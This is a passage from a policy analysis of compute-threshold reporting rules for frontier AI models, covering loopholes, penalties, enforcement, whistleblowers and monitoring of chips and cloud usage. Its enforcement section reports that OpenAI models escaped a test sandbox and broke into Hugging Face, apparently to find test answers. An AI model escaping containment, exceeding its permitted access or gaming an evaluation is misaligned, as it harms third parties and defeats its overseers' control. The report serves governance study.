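Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a good test of whether a threshold covers the models that matter. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The company then built R1 from it. If the later stages of training took 20% of the total, R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch's guess is that o1 probably exceeded 10^25 operations.

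Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a similar design. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 32 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
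| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| ESM3 (protein model) | 10^24 | No | No |

As the table shows, some Chinese models exceed the European threshold, and larger successors to the others may have crossed it since. But in 2025 a developer could come near the frontier in some important skills with a third of the compute that triggers notification in Europe, or about 3% of the American threshold.

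The last row shows a different kind of gap. ESM3, which generates proteins, would have been above the American threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, had the order survived, but it is a factor of ten below Europe's general threshold. A model with a narrow purpose can need fewer operations. Erben and colleagues give an example from school mathematics, where researchers raised a small language model's score on a standard test from 45% to 68% with fine-tuning that took about 2% of its original training compute. The small models did not gain the broader reasoning of large ones, but someone who wants help with one dangerous task may not need it.

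Missing these models matters less if the main purpose of reporting is early warning. The first model with a new dangerous ability will often come from one of the largest runs. Pistillo and colleagues argue that if the leading developers act responsibly, society can use the time before smaller developers catch up to understand the danger and prepare defences. On this view, the threshold only needs to cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability. The argument is reasonable for general-purpose models if officials use that time, which may be short. It is much weaker for a model like ESM3, which could have a dangerous ability before any larger general-purpose model does.

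### Capability that the count leaves out

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that improve a model without adding much to its official compute total. Developers have good commercial reasons to use these standard engineering methods, so a model can end up below a threshold without anyone meaning to avoid the law.

Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning measurably improved a language model's general performance, by about 2%, once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning compute toward the threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, but the BIS proposal defined training to include it.

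Developers can also train a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), a technique called distillation. In one common form, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which contain more information than the one word that comes next in an ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. They propose that regulators adjust for this, so that a student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could count as up to 2 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold.

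Europe's rule on synthetic data already covers part of this problem, but some cases remain difficult. A developer who trains a model on the output of another company's model may not know how much computation went into that other model. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher model's computation when it is tailored to the student model, but not the computation used to produce a standard dataset that anyone could reuse. The distinction is sensible, but many capable small models probably owe much of their ability to such datasets.

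Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch.

The fourth technique can improve a model's answers without further training, by letting it work through a problem at greater length or make many attempts and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually make up for using about 100 times less in training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can make many attempts or reason for longer.

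This trade is expensive for a company serving millions of people, but it may be cheap for someone who needs one answer, since an answer that normally costs a cent would cost between one and ten dollars. The method works only within limits, and it tends to do best where wrong attempts are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and programming. They are also easy to recognise when looking for software flaws, because an attacker can run the exploit and see whether it works.

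Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take computation at the time of use into account, but it is hard to see how regulators could do so through a duty to give notice before training. The developer doesn't yet know how much computation users will spend on each answer, and may never know if the weights are public. Their numerical corrections are also uncertain because they come from experiments that other researchers did not design to measure these savings, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge. If a regulator multiplied a developer's total by an uncertain factor of up to ten, the result would no longer be the simple, checkable number that made a compute threshold attractive.

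Developers sometimes merge two separately trained models, and counting the compute for both would overstate what the merged model can do. Erben and colleagues also warn that each new definition of what counts encourages designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose, so regulators would have to keep revising the definition.

### The argument over thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. She expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

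Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which are meant only as a first filter. They agreed that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and that efficiency gains would weaken any fixed threshold, but they expected the weakening to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust.

The reply works for harmless models above the threshold, which a closer review will clear, but a dangerous model below the threshold never gets that review. Heim and Koessler suggest that other laws can partly deal with such models, which is true of some biological tools but doesn't help much with a general-purpose model like R1. Hooker's criticism has held up well as a description of what has happened to the numbers since 2023, but it doesn't offer another way to decide, before training, who should report.

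David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that the thresholds cover too much. In October 2026 he attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and that, by his account, treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). According to the same article, training a leading model now takes about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Others thought the bill too lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*,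 judged it much weaker than a rival proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act.

Sacks has a point about the trend. Performing 10^25 operations takes about seven million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the price will fall. But "most of Silicon Valley" is a considerable exaggeration, because few start-ups train large models from scratch. Most build on other companies' models, and whether a law covers those start-ups depends on how it treats fine-tuning.

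The burden of a low threshold also depends on what firms must do once they cross it. A firm that has just spent $14 million on one run can probably manage paperwork on the scale of the BIS survey. Outside audits and detailed safety plans are much more expensive, so it would make sense to require a short notice at a low threshold and reserve the heavier duties for a higher one. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 is considerably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, so Sacks's other complaint, that models at 10^25 are far behind the frontier, doesn't show that they are safe.

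### Moving the number or adding other tests

Lawmakers can change the threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to track the most advanced models has to rise as the largest runs grow, while one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler add that society may learn to cope with an ability that was once alarming, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

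Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that rises as frontier models use more compute. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year, and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can properly examine only a limited number. They also consider a rule that would automatically set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. If Grok-3 were the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and a run of 10^27 would raise it to 10^26. Developers would find it hard to plan around such a rule, since a competitor's run could change their obligations. Raising the threshold would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B and leave models like R1 even further below it.

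Financial tests, such as California's revenue threshold, protect small companies more directly. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build, and a new laboratory with billions from investors may have almost none. SB 1047 would instead have used the cost of training, with a threshold of $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, that sum buys more operations, so the threshold measured in compute would rise automatically. This would suit anyone who shares Sacks's worry, but a run of a given size could become exempt because chip prices had fallen.

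A trigger based on what models can do would track the danger most closely. An early version of SB 1047 combined this approach with a compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have accounted for better algorithms, but only if developers could predict test scores before training and agree on which tests to use. The final bill dropped this provision. In his veto message, Governor Newsom asked whether rules should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks, but SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

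Capability tests are more useful as a second trigger after training. If a finished model showed a listed ability, its developer would have to report the model, whatever its size. This would cover a future model like R1, provided the developer ran the tests and reported honestly. But officials would lose the months of warning that a notice before training gives them.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Commission's research centre, which proposes counting a model's users. The number of users is a good guide to harms that grow with use, such as mass manipulation or the failure of a widely used service, but not to the risk of a biological weapon, for which one user may be enough.

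Finally, a regulator can designate individual models. The Commission may do this for models below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3. Designation is the most flexible remedy and the only one already in European law that could cover the models in the bottom rows of the table. However, the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it. It can easily learn about a published model like ESM3 or R1, but by then anyone may have downloaded the weights. If a company trains a model below the threshold and keeps it in-house, the Commission may not find out about it.

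### The Commission's review

The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, and governments began pressing it to do so soon after the Act was passed. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France asked in January 2025 for an update by August 2 of that year, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. By July, Germany had joined France in calling for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about catastrophic risks, also supported a revision.

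An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still 10^25 in December.

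The same note gave lower priority to legislation on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant postponing it beyond 2026. Clarifying the criteria may do more to catch dangerous runs than raising the threshold. A higher threshold would spare officials and companies some work on models that are probably harmless, but it would not cover models like ESM3 or R1. Clearer criteria would help the Commission decide when to designate such models.

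## Why a developer would report: legal authority, penalties and enforcement

A developer whose run exceeds a threshold still has to decide whether to report it. The calculation above assumed that officials would learn of 90% of the dangerous runs the rule covers, which is plausible only if most companies report without being forced to. Companies have several reasons to report, and the fines in most of these laws are among the weaker ones.

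### What silence costs

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a company that weighs only money obeys a rule when

p × F > G,

where p is the probability that the government discovers the violation and punishes it, F is the penalty, and G is the company's gain from keeping quiet.

For an ordinary run, G is little more than the cost of the paperwork. BIS's estimate in the Federal Register implies 330 hours a year per company, which would cost about $66,000 at $200 an hour. A $1 million penalty would outweigh this if the chance of punishment were above 6.6%.

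Some companies would gain much more by not reporting. They might want to hide their plans from competitors, or expect officials to ask for tests that would delay a release. Suppose not reporting is worth $10 million to such a company. That is still only about 7% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, which is about $140 million at the rental price used earlier.

The table compares the maximum penalties with these two figures. The European row assumes a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, roughly the annual rate Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026 (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

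| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of a $140 million run | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 0.007% | The fine is too small even if certain |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.7% | One penalty is too small even if certain |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.7% to 2.1% | One penalty is too small even if certain |
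| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here $600 million) | 430% | 1.7% |

The first row would have applied to the American order. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* makes it a crime to wilfully fail to supply required information. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000 to $10,000, which would now rent 100,000 H100s for three minutes. Federal sentencing law allows larger fines for a convicted company, up to $200,000 or twice its gain. A fine of twice the gain would deter a company whenever the chance of punishment exceeded one half, but prosecutors would have to prove how much the company gained by not reporting.

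The prison term is a more serious threat, because an executive can't pass it on to shareholders. The Act is also fairly strong against a company that openly refuses to answer, because a court can order the company to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. None of this helps if officials don't know about the training run.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only large frontier developers face penalties, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report critical safety incidents, but this section sets no penalty if it doesn't. Large developers can be penalized for missing or false documents, unreported incidents, and breaking their own safety frameworks, but not for failing to announce a training run, which the state doesn't require.

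Lawmakers lowered these penalties during the legislative process. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a $140 million run, the caps would have been $14 million and $42 million. New York's legislature passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Hochul's office announced much lower ones in December 2025 as part of the agreement to sign the bill.

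Only the European maximum is large enough to worry a big company that considers only money. But the Commission must set fines in proportion to the violation, and one hundredth of the maximum would be $6 million in this example. The maximum is also based on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far below the current rate for a fast-growing company. A new laboratory with almost no sales would face a maximum of €15 million.

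### What a company can lose besides the fine

Large developers probably comply mainly because, if caught, they would lose customers, contracts and goodwill in addition to paying the fine. If those losses are worth L, developers have a financial reason to report when p × (F + L) > G, where p is the chance of discovery, F is the fine and G is the gain from not reporting. With L at $200 million and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss is $20 million even without a fine, which is enough to deter a $10 million gain.

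Several leading American developers sell to the federal government, which can bar a contractor that breaks the law from new contracts. Investors can also sue a developer that sells shares to the public if it makes misleading statements. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, when it filed an amended registration statement with the securities regulator.

Large companies also have a competitive reason to accept rules that they can afford to follow more easily than their rivals can. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but it called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after its models hacked another company. The hack had left it with a reputation to repair, but one expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

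These pressures are weaker for a company with no public reputation or government customers, and weakest for a secret project run by a foreign state. They are also better at getting a company to file a report than at making the report informative. A company can often satisfy the law easily by choosing what to promise. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, describes how Anthropic did this just before SB 53 took effect. The company had a detailed voluntary safety policy, but to meet the law it published a separate, much thinner document, which defined levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level.

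SB 53 gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because a developer has wide freedom in writing its framework but can be penalised for breaking it, and specific promises can be broken in more ways. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said its strict earlier version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but the same pressure would apply to any company whose report could trigger an expensive delay.

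### Where the power to demand reports comes from

A president can impose a new duty on private companies by executive order only if the order relies on a power that Congress has granted. The Biden administration chose the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The Act lets the president require whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on a clause about industry studies that Congress added in 2003.

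Republican critics and technology trade groups objected that the administration was regulating software with an Act that Congress had written to keep the armed forces supplied. Both sides had a reasonable case. BIS routinely surveys other industries under the same section, and the Act defines national defence to include homeland security. But the power exists only to help administer the Act, and a permanent system of quarterly notices, with questions about whether a model might copy itself, looks more like safety supervision than a study of military supply.

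Two Supreme Court decisions would have helped the critics. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. BIS would probably have won a case about a single survey, but a permanent reporting system would have been harder to defend. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the issue.

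The revocation took only a signature, with no vote in Congress and no requirement to give notice or take comments. If BIS had already finalised its rule, a later administration would normally have had to propose a repeal and consider objections, which usually takes months. A statute lasts longer still, since it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Legislators can also set penalties that fit the reporting duty, and they don't have to present a safety rule as a study of the defence industry.

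But SB 53 could go unenforced, because only California's attorney general can sue to recover its penalties. The revocation left the underlying power in place, so a future president could order another survey under the Defense Production Act without a new law. The power to collect information would last for two years even if the rest of the Act lapsed.

### Legal threats to the state laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California relied on it to block parts of two state reporting laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report to the state how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services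 might expose children to harmful material.

A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to express opinions about the dangers of its own products. This argument is much weaker against a requirement to give notice of a training run, because the notice would consist of facts such as the number of operations and the start date. Governments routinely require comparable facts from businesses. The two precedents also fit SB 53 imperfectly, because they involved companies' judgements about lawful speech, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A successful challenge would probably end some of the written risk assessments but leave a plain duty to notify.

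Federal law is a greater threat, because Congress can override state laws entirely. Congress rejected a first proposal to ban state AI regulation, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general then opposed a similar provision in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, but lawsuits and uncertainty can discourage a state from enforcing one. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, as Gallagher notes.

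Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a more recent proposal, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. No one had formally introduced the draft. Officials would learn more than they do under California's law if the federal framework required developers to give notice of a training run, and less if it overrode state laws without that requirement.

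*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also violate California law.

### Europe's reach over foreign companies

The EU can regulate American and Chinese developers because the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU first. The Commission can fine the company for a deliberate or negligent violation, and it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Losing access to the European market could be worse than the fine for a company with many customers there.

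This power is weak against a developer that doesn't sell in the EU. The Act wouldn't cover its models, and the Commission would have trouble collecting money from a company with no assets or customers there.

When the duty begins is also open to argument. Article 52 can require notification before training starts, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could claim that it doesn't have to notify anyone until it is ready to sell. The Commission has good reason to reject that reading, which would defeat much of the purpose of Article 52. But a company that wanted to delay could probably find lawyers to defend it.

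### The enforcement record

As of December 5, 2026, no government had announced a penalty against a developer for failing to report a training run or for breaking SB 53, but the record is short. BIS sent out its survey once and never said publicly whether any company failed to answer. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027.

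No late or missing notification to the Commission has become public either. This is only weak evidence that companies are complying, because notifications are confidential. The list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish would let outsiders roughly check compliance against Epoch AI's estimates of which models exceed 10^25 operations.

California has the most developed record. About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI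 appeared not to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. It also said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, but acknowledged that the tests were indirect and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

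The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If it did bring a case, OpenAI's defence might work better against a charge of misstating its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its framework, because SB 53's exception for acting reasonably and in good faith covers only false statements. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's document meant. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before the model is released.

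A more serious case followed in July, when several OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack with their usual safety filters off. The models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident.

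The reason is the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this exception as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is questionable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not intend the models to leave the test environment. But even if the exception didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased, so OpenAI had a plausible reason not to report.

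Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that one of the models involved in the attack appeared to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to put safeguards in place at that level before continuing development. If Calvin and Johnston are right, OpenAI may have violated its framework even though it did not have to report the incident.

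Bonta, the attorney general, told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office was then investigating xAI over sexual images that its chatbot had generated without people's consent, which SB 53 does not cover. By the end of September, the office had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. In an interview that month, Bonta said his team was also looking very closely at Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*).

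The investigation need not depend on SB 53. Bonta said developers had a responsibility to ensure that their models "do not perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", including during testing, which is a broader duty than any in that law. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) includes his statement and describes reports of an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. OpenAI said on September 30 that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations affected by its models' misbehaviour. Other companies had learned a good deal about these failures by then, but largely because Hugging Face detected one and OpenAI reviewed its records.

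In November 2026 four private groups, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order under California's general law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, and they must show they lost money or property. The suit could still matter for reporting, because a court that let it proceed could require the companies to hand over internal documents.

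The first official figures on SB 53 will come from California's Office of Emergency Services, which must report each year from January 1, 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may not reveal which companies reported anything. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

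### Employees as a source of evidence

A company that hides a large run has to rely on many people to keep quiet. Suppose 200 employees know that the company should have reported a run, and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities within a year. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

With only 20 such employees, the probability falls to 0.18. Assuming independence makes both figures too high, because colleagues share loyalties and often own stock in the company. Many who work on a run also won't know whether the legal department has reported it. Still, employees may be a better way to find hidden runs than technical or intelligence methods, and laws can make it safer for employees to speak.

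SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to silence covered employees, and from retaliating against those who disclose certain dangers or violations. The protection covers disclosures to recipients including the attorney general, federal authorities and the employee's managers (California Legislature). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to update the person who reported a concern every month and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). Luskin (2025) welcomed the law for recognising that employees need a secure channel and have to know their rights.

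The main weakness of the whistleblower protections is that they cover too few people. Latham & Watkins describe covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. This includes much of a safety team, but probably not the engineers who run the computing cluster or the finance staff who pay for it. Those engineers and finance staff are the most likely to know that a company has understated its training compute. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

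Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law. An engineer who told the attorney general about a false statement in a safety report could rely on it. An engineer who disclosed a danger that involved no violation probably could not, and many dangers remain legal under SB 53.

The remedies are also modest. Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that a whistleblower who sues under SB 53 can obtain a court order and legal fees. The order might restore a lost job, but the law doesn't provide compensation for a damaged career or a share of the penalty, which some American whistleblower programmes offer. The list of recipients also excludes outside safety evaluators. Three OpenAI researchers were dismissed in autumn 2026 after contact with such evaluators.

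The EU's AI Office opened a secure channel in November 2025 through which people can report suspected violations anonymously and exchange messages with officials. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. An employee in California could also use the channel to tell the Commission about a training run that the company should have reported. If the company found out and fired the employee, however, European law would probably be of little help in an American court.

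## Finding large training runs that nobody reported

A large training run leaves traces outside the company that carries it out, in the records of the chip seller, the electricity supplier and, if the company rents its machines, their owner. A government could use these records to find a run that the developer did not report, but so far the rules rely on developers' own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the European, American and British arrangements had an independent technical way to check whether developers had disclosed the relevant runs.

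In the calculation above, finding hidden runs adds little. If developers report 80% of dangerous runs and nobody finds the rest, the chance of averting the harm is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.096. Finding half of the rest raises it only to 0.108. The larger benefit is probably that the risk of being caught deters developers from hiding runs.

### Reports of large clusters

One way to find unreported runs is to require reports from the owners of computing clusters as well as from developers. The BIS proposal in the Federal Register would have required anyone in the United States, and American companies' foreign branches, to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Owners would have had to report even if they didn't train models themselves. If a developer rented such a cluster and didn't report its run, officials would still have heard about the cluster from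 its owner.

BIS's proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. The executive order's definition covered only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" (quoted in Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*). The proposal left those words out, so several buildings with fast enough links between them could have counted as one cluster.

The size threshold left a large gap, because a company could have carried out a reportable run in about two months on a cluster that nobody had to report. A cluster of 50,000 H100s has half the speed that would have triggered a report. At 40% utilisation, it performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would reach the European threshold for a run in the same time.

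A company that wants to hide a run also has a reason to hide its cluster, so cluster reports help most when the owner and the developer are different companies. The proposal would have made hiding a little harder for a company that had already reported once. For seven more quarters, the company would have had to confirm to BIS in writing that it had nothing new to report, so hiding a new run would have required a false statement.

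### Chip sales and a chip registry

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting at only a few places. A chip count also shows fairly directly how much training someone could do, while a large building with a lot of cooling equipment might contain almost any kind of computer.

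Chip makers and the firms that build and sell servers have the best records. Chaudhry, writing to BIS for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wanted the agency to collect them. Under this proposal, chip makers would report large purchases and the buyers' identities, data centres would report how many chips of each type they had, and developers would report which hardware they used for each run. BIS would keep a registry of the chips in large clusters, and buyers would report resales.

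The American government has instead focused on exported chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report them. BIS may therefore learn more about an American company's purchases for a site in Malaysia than about its purchases for one in Texas.

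Sales records identify the first buyer, so they may be useless after two resales, and they don't cover smuggled chips. A new registry would also have to find millions of chips that companies have already sold. If it covered five million H100s and lost track of even 1% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in two months.

Checking where chips are could help find unreported training runs. A trusted server sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the location down to a region. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, since another machine could then answer in its place. Sources disagree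 about how soon the method could work. Chaudhry wrote in 2024 that many current chips already had the necessary features, while *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that older chips without suitable firmware can't be upgraded. If Rahman is right, the method won't be able to locate those older chips for as long as they remain useful.

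### Customer checks by cloud providers

A developer that rents its computers can't easily hide the size of a training run from the provider. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, how long the customer uses them and how they are connected, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. Ansari considers these records the most immediately available form of monitoring.

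But each provider sees only its own customers. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) on H100s at 40% utilisation. If a customer splits the work equally between two providers, each sees about 35 million. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would keep a running total for each customer and issue a warning when it reached a set fraction of the threshold. Someone would still have to add up the totals from different providers. Monitoring by providers also doesn't cover a company that owns its machines, and some providers have a financial interest in their largest customers. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

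In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and determine whether those customers were using American data centres to train AI models (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024). The checks would have covered a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own it (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*). This would have helped identify a foreign developer that rented through a shell company. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make similar checks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the proposal.

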